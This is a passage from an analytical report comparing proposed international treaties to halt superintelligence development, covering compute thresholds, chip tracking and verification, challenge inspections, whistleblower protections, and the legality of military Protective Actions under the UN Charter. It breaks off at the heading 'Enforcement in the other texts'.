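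ControlAI proposes a way to tighten the rules without lowering the compute threshold. Regulators would test AI systems against remote workers, and a system that outperformed them would be treated as having crossed a compute threshold, however little computation had gone into it. The model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP would then come under the stricter rules as soon as it passed the test. This would save time and avoid a veto, but officials would first have to agree on a test that everyone trusted. Miotti wants governments to start developing one now and expects the first attempts to be imperfect.

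The plan calls for national regulators with “adequate independence from political decision-making”. They could stop training runs, revoke licences permanently, prosecute individuals, and dissolve a company and auction its assets. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, another entry in the Apart Research sprint, argues that such independence is unrealistic in China's one-party system. It gives the example of Ant Group, a financial technology company. In 2020 regulators blocked its share sale at the last minute, under pressure from central authorities alarmed by its founder Jack Ma's criticism of financial regulation.

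The same critique proposes aiming for competence, transparency and outside oversight instead. China's civil nuclear industry shows that this can work. Its regulators answer to ministries led by the Communist Party but cooperate with IAEA inspectors. Party control might even help, because officials in Beijing could order a laboratory to comply. But a regulator that obeys the leadership offers no protection if the leadership decides to break the treaty.

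ControlAI would also require cloud providers to be able to shut down a dangerous model. One reader of the plan worried that companies would hesitate to shut a model down because they would lose money. The reader suggested giving the regulator the power to do so and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly.

The Conditional Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would leave oversight to an international network of AI safety institutes instead of a council. Scientists could probably respond to new evidence faster than diplomats. However, the recommendations include no voting rule, so it is unclear what would happen if the British institute wanted to lower the threshold and the American one did not.

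The institutes also belong to governments, which can change their mission. In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The international network of institutes that governments launched in November 2024 had ten members at the time, not including China. A pause ordered by a network without China would leave out one of the two countries that matter most.

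The 2023 Prohibition Treaty only obliges its parties to negotiate an agency later. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* cites the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention as models. The NPT could be short partly because the IAEA already existed to carry out inspections, and the Chemical Weapons Convention created the OPCW in its own text. The Prohibition Treaty has no existing agency to rely on and does not create one. Its parties would have to review the cap every year, and until they had an agency, their diplomats would have to work out each reduction without a common technical staff. Leaving the agency for later makes the treaty easier to sign, but it postpones the most difficult negotiation until after the cap has taken effect.

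### One exempt laboratory

Some proposals would give an international body the right to build AI that everyone else is banned from building. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, October 2023), published a month before their treaty, proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) alongside a global compute cap. MAGIC would put the development of the most advanced AI under what Miotti and Wasil call democratic oversight. Bilge's TAISC similarly reserves large training runs for a joint laboratory. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) also suggests confining very high-risk AI to an international joint laboratory.

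The case for such a laboratory is that competition makes AI development more dangerous. A company that stops to investigate a strange result may lose its lead, but a laboratory with no rivals could take as long as it needed. Its researchers could study how advanced systems fail, which is difficult under a complete ban. Countries would also have more reason to accept the cap if they shared in the laboratory's results.

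Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now because nobody, “including regulators or an international standards body”, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. An international laboratory that trained a superintelligence with today's methods would understand it no better than a company would. Without rivals, the laboratory would have no need to rush, which would remove one cause of accidents, but it still would not know how to align the system.

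This objection is strong against a laboratory that may build superintelligence, but weaker against one with its own compute limit. TAISC's cap for its joint laboratory, for example, is only about six times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Such a laboratory could study models not much larger than those companies have already released. But this cap is as much a guess as the general one, and it is set at a higher, riskier level.

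A joint laboratory would also be powerful even if its AI stayed under control. The host country might seize it, a spy might steal its models, and scientists might take what they had learned back to national projects. *AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, which builds on MAGIC, warns against concentrating power in unelected hands and adds safeguards to keep its own proposed agency from becoming too strong. The agency would control computing resources and would at first make decisions as the European Coal and Steel Community, the 1950s forerunner of the European Union, did. That community's nine-member authority could bind member states by majority vote. The United States and China would have to surrender more control to such an agency than to any body in the MIRI draft.

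MIRI's team includes a joint project among its suggested conditions for lifting the halt, but would want a mature science of alignment first. Supporters of an exempt laboratory would start it during the halt, partly to develop that science. The two-member Council could in principle allow this under the CTB's power to make exceptions to the training limit, though either the United States or China could veto the exception.

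## How compliance would be checked

The Council can act only on violations that somebody has found, whether it has two member governments or fifteen. Five of the MIRI draft's fifteen articles deal mainly with finding violations, because Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Inspectors would mostly track chips, since training an advanced model takes thousands of them.

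### From the factory to a declared site

Under Article VI, the CTB coordinates monitoring of the factories that make logic chips (the main processors) and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory AI chips need), and of those that test, package and assemble the parts. Inspectors then track each chip through sale and transport until its owner installs it at a declared site. If inspectors cannot track a factory's output, the factory must stop making AI chips.

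The plan looks feasible because inspectors would have few factories to watch. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips come from versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also cites TSMC's market share to argue that a verification system would need the consent of relatively few players. Some of the same processes produce smartphone chips, but inspectors could recognise an AI chip by its large memory and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits. The argument is weaker for China, whose own industry already makes some notable AI chips and will add more plants to inspect as it grows.

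The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at factory gates under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. For up to thirteen years, each side could station inspectors outside certain former missile plants to weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Chips are harder to check because inspectors can tell little about what a chip can do by looking at it. The MIRI draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex.

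The Council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would allow owners to replace old chips but prevent a state from stockpiling them for a breakout, a dash to build superintelligence before others can stop it. The CTB would normally approve chip sales between parties, but sales of chip-making equipment would need the consent of the whole Council, because a state that left the agreement could use the equipment for much longer than it could use chips. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

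Article V covers existing chips. Within 120 days, each state must find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, bring it into a declared facility and send the CTB a register. The register lists the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States must update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, they must give 14 days' notice and get the CTB's approval. A broken chip counts as working until officials have certified its destruction.

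Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Some rival plans would monitor only new chips, on the grounds that these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total.

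### How small a cluster inspectors could find

Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Such a site has substations, transmission lines and waste heat that satellites can detect. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use comparable amounts of power, so the MIRI report suggests inspectors might visit every smelter to make sure none has become a secret data centre. Small clusters are harder to find this way, since sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

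An appendix to the MIRI draft compares ways of finding clusters of different sizes and sets a target date for each. The power figures below are based on 700 watts per chip.

| H100s in cluster | Power for the chips | Time to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ban | Target date for monitoring | Best ways for other states to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records, inspections |
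| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | Day 100 | The same |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, whistleblowers |

Scher and colleagues say that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think detection may become quite difficult below 100 chips. At that size, investigators would depend on sales records from chip makers and server companies, and on people who had built or worked at the site. The records are incomplete. The team estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

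A few large data centres hold most of the world's AI chips, so the first days of monitoring would cover most of the computing power. Small clusters would take much longer, and the appendix contradicts the agreement on the timing. Article V gives states 120 days to declare every covered cluster, but in the appendix's timetable, clusters of 16 to 100 chips could take up to two years. A state that followed the appendix could be in breach of Article V for about 20 months.

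Negotiators could fix this by writing the stages into Article V. The drafters consider a staged deadline but worry that it would give states more opportunity to hide chips. The delay matters less for the smallest clusters because they would take so long to complete a forbidden run, though that time shrinks as algorithms improve.

### What the chips are doing

Once the chips are in declared sites, Article VII requires continuous checks on how their owners use them. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras could watch each site, and instruments could measure its power, heat and network traffic for signs of what the chips were doing. Operators would also declare what they were running, and the CTB could have some of that work rerun to check the declarations.

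*If you can't trust, then verify* describes a way to do such reruns that might protect an operator's secrets. One computer calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every output file but can do nothing else with the files. A second computer takes a small sample of the traffic, repeats the calculations and compares the new fingerprints with the originals. It can also inspect the sample closely, for example to look for bomb-making instructions. It works in a secure environment and releases only a signed message stating that the work complied with the treaty and that the results matched.

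A small sample can be enough because a large training run involves many separate steps. If the second computer checked a random 1% of the traffic, it would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of 300 forbidden items (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This assumes that the equipment records all the traffic and can recognise forbidden work.

Limits on hardware could make checking simpler. With 2025 algorithms, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow network cables would let a data centre run existing models but not train large new ones. The CTB could also restrict the chips' speed or the numerical formats they use.

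If the CTB decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance, the “AI hardware must be powered off”, and inspectors or approved instruments verify that it stays off. Under this rule, poor verification technology would leave more chips idle instead of letting more training go unchecked, so owners would have a strong reason to cooperate. But in the first months, a state might have to shut down ordinary AI services until inspectors and equipment arrived.

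Some private businesses already work under continuous inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors in every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors present. These inspectors work for their own country's government, whereas Article VII would bring foreign officials into buildings that may hold commercial or military secrets. For the most sensitive sites, including those of armed forces and intelligence agencies, the CTB could rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues concede that other parties might consider this unfair. Less physical access would also make it harder to inspect some of the sites a rival government would most want to see.

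It would be harder to check what existing models were doing. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher wrote that benign activity is difficult to separate from dangerous activity, and that some verification methods might not be feasible. His team warns that checking inference could become more expensive, or even impossible, if AI grows more capable before an agreement takes effect.

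### How ready the technology is

On-chip verification would replace some of the inspectors with security features in the chips. These features could report where a chip was or what kind of work it was doing, and the Council might be able to disable the chip remotely. In 2024 Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security estimated that features robust enough to use against capable states would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might take only months.

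When Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025, they knew of no significant progress and thought the work would take two to five more years. Chip makers would then have to produce secure chips, or engineers would have to retrofit old ones. Aarne and colleagues thought producing secure chips might take four years. Scher and colleagues hope retrofitting would take only one or two, if governments already knew where the chips were. On these figures, remote monitoring could replace centralised sites in late 2028 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 2034.

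*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about data centres, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It finds that states could verify rules on the development and use of AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes requires narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that the parties have verified together. Verifying some other kinds of agreement would require only existing hardware.

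*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that physical inspections could start immediately if governments granted access to their data centres. A March 2026 summary from MIRI describes inspectors who would count chips, check for tampering, audit security and install cameras. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible form of verification, followed by remote sensing, inspections and, last, hardware in the chips. An agreement that took effect in 2027 would therefore depend mainly on human inspectors, and would need more of them than any AI institute now employs.

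### Checking research

A ban on research needs different checks, because new algorithms can't be detected through sales records or power use. Article IX of the MIRI draft requires each state to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to restricted topics and explains where the limits are. The agency would also penalise violations and provide a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident.

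The CTB's Research Controls division could add international checks. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones. The division could also monitor where these people worked. The United States and China could place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies.

Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can do the most advanced work. They counted 2,708 contributors listed in six developers' announcements and technical papers, from 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Some companies, including Anthropic and xAI, publish too little for their contributors to be counted this way, so the team estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. The group essential to building the best models probably numbers in the hundreds. David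 Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing power.

Fifty interviewers, each doing two interviews a week, could see all 5,000 researchers at the leading companies once a year. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more have at least basic technical knowledge. The research ban also covers chips, and the most relevant hardware companies employ around a million people. Scher's team suggests monitoring those companies instead of their employees, since a small group could not build a modern chip factory.

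The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills to other countries. Many AI researchers would need new jobs under a halt, and paying them to do other work might keep them away from secret projects more reliably than penalties would.

The draft weakens the interviews by letting the researcher's own government oversee them to prevent misconduct. A scientist who knew about a secret state project would be unlikely to reveal it in front of an official from that state. The drafters also admit that governments might miss small projects, especially in branches of AI that need little hardware. The estimate of 5,000 covers only people, but AI systems were doing a growing share of research by late 2026.

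Tracking thousands of scientists would also give governments a tool for repression. Scher and colleagues accept that states could abuse these powers, but they consider the alternative worse, because a superintelligence that stayed under control might give unrivalled power to perhaps one to ten people. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and oversight by several countries as safeguards. This is a reasonable answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but a reader who doubts that it is coming would see a large loss of liberty for little benefit. An authoritarian government might also ignore the safeguards.

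### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Under Article X, the CTB would collect what the parties discovered through "National Technical Means", the usual arms-control term for satellites, intercepted signals and other remote sensing. It would have no spies or satellites of its own. Each party would promise not to interfere with the others' methods or deliberately conceal anything from them, wording that comes from the 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences. Scher and colleagues see no need to require states to spy on one another, since any government that feared superintelligence would already want to.

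People who work inside a military building can report activity that satellites cannot detect. Article X protects anyone who in good faith reports violations such as “concealed chips, undeclared data centers, prohibited training or research”, along with their family members and close associates. Parties may not dismiss, prosecute, threaten or otherwise punish these people, and confidentiality agreements cannot stop them from reporting. The CTB must provide secure reporting channels with the option of anonymity. Parties also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit.

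These provisions go further than those in nuclear agreements, under which informants must rely on their own country's law. The asylum clause has precedents in American law. A 1949 act allowed the CIA to bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 act offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The drafters considered paying whistleblowers but left this out because states might see it as bribing their citizens to betray them.

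The clause could be particularly useful against a secret AI project, because some of the people working on it might fear the result. But a government that was already breaking the agreement would probably also break its promise not to retaliate. Asylum would help only those who managed to leave the country, so the anonymous channel might matter more.

### Challenge inspections and the consensus rule

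A government that suspects an undeclared site may request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. Once the Council approves the request, the state concerned has 24 hours to grant access. Meanwhile, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The requesting and inspected states must both approve the inspectors, whom the CTB would help them choose from lists prepared in advance. No state has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

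Approval requires consensus, so the United States and China can each block an inspection on its own soil or an ally's. No other party has this power. Routine checks at declared sites do not need a vote, so the veto protects only the sites a Council member has failed to declare.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under Article IX of the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the whole Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. The head of the organisation also chooses the inspectors, so the inspected state cannot reject the team. MIRI's book draft had an intermediate rule, under which a majority vote of the Council could approve an inspection.

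| | What the Council must do | Can the accused state block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Nothing; three quarters must vote to stop an inspection | No |
| Book draft, September 2025 | Approve it by majority | No |
| MIRI draft, November 2025 | Approve it by consensus | Yes, if it is the United States or China |

A better voting rule would not be enough. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, observes that states tend not to use these inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. It proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. A monitoring network would look for such activity in data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use. This would solve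 the problem of reluctant accusers, but some alarms would be false. It would help against the United States or China only if the trigger also bypassed their vetoes.

The limit of 20 inspections might also be too low. Visits to all of China's aluminium smelters would exceed it, though Article X does not say whether such visits would count. The number is partly a political choice. In 1963, the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

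The MIRI draft addresses the veto by having the United States and China each carry out their own verification. The CTB would give both countries everything it received or produced; under Article X, it “does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC”. If the United States refused an inspection, China would still have the American chip registers, the monitoring data from declared sites, its own satellite images and reports from informants. It could also treat the refusal as a reason for suspicion.

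This arrangement would work best for large data centres, which satellites can find without anyone's permission. It would be less effective at finding clusters of a few hundred chips, because inspections are among the most useful tools at that size and intelligence cannot fully replace them. It would also hurt an innocent state that refused an inspection to protect an unrelated military secret, because its rival could not rule out a violation. The two governments could reduce this problem by giving up their vetoes over a few inspections each year. Other parties would remain at a disadvantage because the CTB has no duty to share all its information with them.

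### Lighter checks in the other texts

The 2023 Prohibition Treaty relies on states to report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips. In Article V of *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, the parties recognise that the procedure must allow others to verify these reports and detect secret facilities. The article does not explain how, and only commits the parties to “negotiate in good faith” on access for independent evaluators. The United Nations brief warns that self-reporting by AI developers cannot replace external verification, and the same objection applies to self-reporting by states.

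Article VIII of that treaty adds a hotline between national leaders and a similar channel for civilian AI developers, who would have to report evidence of dangerous AI or of violations. States must also establish “appropriate protections” for whistleblowers. The treaty does not mention asylum, so it would offer less protection to someone whose own government was running the forbidden project.

The Conditional Treaty would rely more on companies. Cloud providers would report how much computation their customers used and, under "Know Your Customer" rules like those for banks, establish who each customer is and what the customer intends to do. Regulators could then notice a developer approaching the threshold even if it owned no chips. Scholefield and colleagues also recommend tracking chip sales, customs data, payments and energy use, with routine or challenge inspections of facilities. They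 suggest that an international institution might carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

The Conditional Treaty's list of checks does not specify who could order an inspection, how quickly a state would have to open a site or whether it could refuse. It also has no whistleblower clause, although the paper elsewhere supports letting citizens report harm from AI. The treaty could rely on lighter checks than the MIRI draft in one respect, because most companies could continue training and would have less to hide. But once an institute had ordered a pause, other governments would need to know that the developer had stopped.

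The lowest compute limits in *A Narrow Path* are much higher than MIRI's, so the plan's international agency would have far fewer sites to find, and most of them would be large enough to show up in power data or satellite images.

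## Enforcement against violators and states outside the treaty

If inspectors or spies find a forbidden project, Articles XI and XII of the MIRI draft give the parties a series of steps for stopping it, which starts with a written question and can end in an air strike.

| Step | Who takes it | Time limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the suspected party | Any party | Acknowledgement within 36 hours, explanation within 5 days |
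| Adjudication | Executive Council, with technical help from the CTB | If the answer does not settle the matter; no deadline |
| Extra monitoring or restrictions, surrender of AI hardware, a call for sanctions, or a recommendation of Protective Actions | Executive Council | A finding that the party broke the agreement |
| Protective Actions: sabotage, seizure of chips, military strikes | Any party, alone | “Credible evidence” of activities aimed at superintelligence |

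The early steps follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a suspected state ten days to reply. Scher and colleagues cut this to five days because AI changes quickly, and they think even that may be too long. In five days, 10,000 H100s could finish four training runs at the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips nearly four months, so a five-day delay would matter less.

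The Council could take much longer to rule, since Article XI sets no deadline. The drafters hope that states will wait for a ruling before using force, but a frightened government would not know how long it had to wait.

The Council's most effective remedy for stopping a project would be the surrender of hardware, because a developer cannot train a large model without chips. Sanctions only raise the cost of continuing. But surrender requires the government's cooperation, and a government determined to build superintelligence would probably refuse.

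### Protective Actions

Under Article XII, any party may act without the Council's permission against a state or private group that is working towards superintelligence or “imminently intends” to. The party may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, or disable or destroy hardware by military force. It needs credible evidence, but under the presumption clause an unauthorised training run above the limits counts as an attempt at superintelligence.

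The article sets these limits:

- Force is a last resort. Except in “emergencies and time-sensitive situations”, a state first tries measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker minimises harm to civilians “wherever practical, subject to mission requirements”.
- Nobody may use the action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims. Permanent occupation is prohibited.
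- The attacker publishes a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
- The action ends once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed.
- The Council reviews the action afterwards and can apply the remedies in Article XI if it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted.

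In return, the parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions.

Several of these limits depend on the attacker's own judgement. The draft does not define an emergency, and a government could call almost any training run time-sensitive. The public statement can wait until "security permits". Article I commits the parties to the dispute process to avoid unnecessary Protective Actions, but Article XII does not list that process among the steps to try first. The promise not to retaliate covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, and a country that has lost a data centre will usually deny that the attack met them.

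The later review is weak for a different reason, because an attacker on the Council could veto a finding against itself. The September 2025 version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, also required the Council to report its review to a conference of all the parties, which could at least have made the attacker defend its evidence before other governments. The November draft does not require this report.

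### States that never joined

Article VI sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips, and of the equipment to make them, to buyers outside the coalition. Parties also need the CTB's authorisation to sell non-members other advanced chips, and Article II defines "advanced" as anything made on a 28-nanometre process or better. Manufacturers introduced that process around 2011, so the rule covers the main processor in nearly every current phone and laptop. It is unclear whether selling a finished phone would count as transferring the chip inside it.

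Non-members could still rent monitored chips in a member's data centre over the internet. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties could cut off this access too, along with access to AI models, if they needed to apply more pressure. They cite as precedents the Western export controls on the Communist bloc during the Cold War, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and recent American controls on AI chips. This part of the plan has a fairly strong legal basis, since governments can usually refuse to export sensitive technology. World Trade Organization rules restrict export bans but contain an exception for essential security interests.

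Article XII also exposes non-members to force. It applies to any state, "whether a Party or a non-Party", including one that has withdrawn. But only parties can use the dispute process in Article XI, so an accused non-member would have no right to five days to explain itself and could not use the process to complain about an unjustified attack.

The draft is also inconsistent about what makes a non-member a target. Article XII requires evidence of work aimed at superintelligence. But the notes on Article VI list the ability to make and own chips “without a protective response from other states” as a reason to join, which suggests that a country outside the coalition might provoke a response just by having the chips. Negotiators would need to resolve this in the text, since it is crucial for a government that wants to run a modest national data centre.

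### What the UN Charter permits

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. It has two accepted exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence “if an armed attack occurs”. The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 and adds that the scale and speed of the danger may require states to act pre-emptively.

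Lawyers have long disagreed about how early self-defence can begin. On the strictest reading, a state has to wait for the attack. Many governments accept action against an imminent attack, a view that goes back to the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, said the need for self-defence must be “instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation”. In 2002 the United States claimed a much wider right to strike, even when the time and place of an enemy attack were uncertain. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General rejected this claim in 2004 and advised states to go to the Security Council about threats that were not yet imminent.

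A training run fits badly even into the middle view. Article XII requires that dangerous AI work be imminent, while the *Caroline* test requires an imminent attack. A country that trains a large model may not intend to attack anyone, and any harm would come from a machine it had failed to control. Defenders of the clause could reply that nobody may be able to act once a superintelligence exists, so the threat has to count as imminent when the last chance to stop it arrives. This is a serious argument, but it extends the law well beyond what most governments accept. When Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building a bomb with it, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter.

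The parties' promise not to call a Protective Action aggression would not make it lawful if it broke Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, because under Article 103 a state's duties under the Charter prevail over its duties under any other treaty. A state can consent to foreign forces on its territory, but lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier still holds if the current government objects.

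Cyprus shows what can happen under such a clause. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey the right to act with the sole aim of restoring the island's constitutional order. Turkey invoked this right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish troops are still there. The MIRI draft explicitly bans permanent occupation, which the 1960 treaty did not, but an occupying army can always describe its stay as temporary.

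The case against non-members is weaker still, because a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state without its consent, a rule stated in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A non-member cannot violate Article IV of an agreement it never signed, although Article XII is worded as if it could. A non-member that was attacked would also keep its right of self-defence and could ask its allies for help. An ally that belonged to the coalition would have promised the attacker not to retaliate, and might have to break either that promise or its defence pact with the non-member.

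The Security Council offers a sounder route. Its decisions bind every UN member, including states outside the coalition, and need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. If the United States and China both wanted to stop a third country, only Russia, Britain or France could veto the resolution. Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII as a precedent for lawful force, but Chapter VII leaves the decision to the Council, whereas Article XII lets each party decide for itself. In the draft, an appeal to the Council is only one of several steps a state might try first. Requiring that appeal in every case except a genuine emergency would give most Protective Actions a much stronger legal basis, though it would not help against a permanent member, which could veto the resolution.

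### Why MIRI writes the threat down

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated. They state it because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, and a government is more likely to be deterred if it knows the consequences in advance. An explicit clause can also set limits that an unwritten threat lacks. They think states that understood the danger would act even without such a clause. MIRI describes the agreement as an attempt to avert war by giving worried governments other options, such as inspections and the dispute process.

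Other provisions would make the threat more credible. Once chips are in a few declared buildings, other states can disable them more easily. The drafters believe data centres can probably be shut down without much harm to bystanders, even near cities. They ask for AI chips to be kept apart from other computers to simplify verification, but this might also spare some hospital and banking systems in an attack.

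Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a similar threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, and expecting this would deter states from trying, much as the fear of retaliation deters nuclear war. The MIRI draft would add a shared numerical limit, so governments would know more precisely what might provoke an attack.

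MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) instead compares the agreement to a wartime alliance between rivals, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler, or the truce between China's Nationalists and Communists while they fought Japan. States would make large sacrifices and work with partners they find distasteful because they faced something worse. In this view, the coalition exists to defeat a threat, and deterrence is not enough because some governments and companies will believe they can win the race and will keep going. The coalition would therefore have to make it impossible to build superintelligence by unsafe methods.

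MIRI's comparison with past alliances explains why the United States and China might cooperate, but it is less helpful on enforcement because the members of those alliances shared an outside enemy. Under a halt, the violator might be a member, or a company in a member's capital. Britain's wartime alliance with the Soviet Union, for example, did not involve asking Stalin to accept strikes on Soviet factories. None of the seven alliances on MIRI's list lasted more than about ten years, and the halt might last for decades. MIRI concedes that the threat might not seem clear, external or possible to defeat, though it expects the danger to become clearer with time.

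A reader of *The Coalition*, commenting on the forum LessWrong, thought the United States and China should concentrate on keeping advanced AI from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, because fighting each other over it would be very risky. The two could form such a coalition even if neither believed that AI was hard to control, since each would still fear an obedient superintelligence in a rival's hands. This may be more realistic than treating all states as formally equal, as the draft does. Neither country could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so in practice Protective Actions would mostly threaten weaker states.

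Whether an attack is proportionate depends on how dangerous one thinks superintelligence is. The draft's notes describe a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". A government that believed this could justify running some risk of nuclear war to prevent it, while one that thought the danger remote would regard the same strike as plain aggression. The parties would have endorsed MIRI's view by signing the preamble, but a non-member would not have, and it might have stayed out because it disagreed.

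A government that wanted a war for other reasons could also use the clause as a pretext. Any party may invoke it, including one with an old border dispute. A party can easily allege a secret chip cluster that the accused state would struggle to disprove, and the attacker assesses its own evidence. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. The ban on regime change in Article XII would have forbidden that invasion on paper, but it would not have corrected the intelligence. Requiring another country's experts to examine the evidence before any strike, except in an emergency, would address this better than a review afterwards.

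### What earlier actions achieved

Scher and colleagues list several cases where states used sanctions, sabotage or bombing against weapons programmes, but do not assess the results, which were mixed. The bombing campaigns appear to have worked less well than the inspections.

In Iraq, UN inspectors supervised the destruction of chemical weapons and missiles after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq obstructed them, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days in Operation Desert Fox. The inspectors had left just before the attack and did not return for almost four years. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Inspections and sanctions had done the most to disarm Iraq, and the bombing deprived other countries of their best source of information about its weapons. The Osirak strike,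 which is not on MIRI's list, destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then expanded its nuclear weapons effort in secret.

Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. It killed nobody and may have delayed the programme by months or longer. Iran replaced the machines and had about 19,000 installed a few years later. Sanctions and negotiation achieved more. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium and put roughly two thirds of its centrifuges into storage under inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year.

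In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment was that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

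An attack on an AI project might cause a longer delay than these did. Iran could build new centrifuges at home, but few countries can make advanced AI chips, so a state under a chip embargo might need many years to replace a destroyed data centre. But the project could copy its model weights and training code to another country in advance, and bombing would not destroy what the researchers have learned. A strike would work best against a project that still needed much more computation, and would be nearly useless once a dangerous model was finished. The Iraqi and Iranian cases also suggest that the target would hide its next project more carefully and let fewer inspectors in.

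### Enforcement in the other texts

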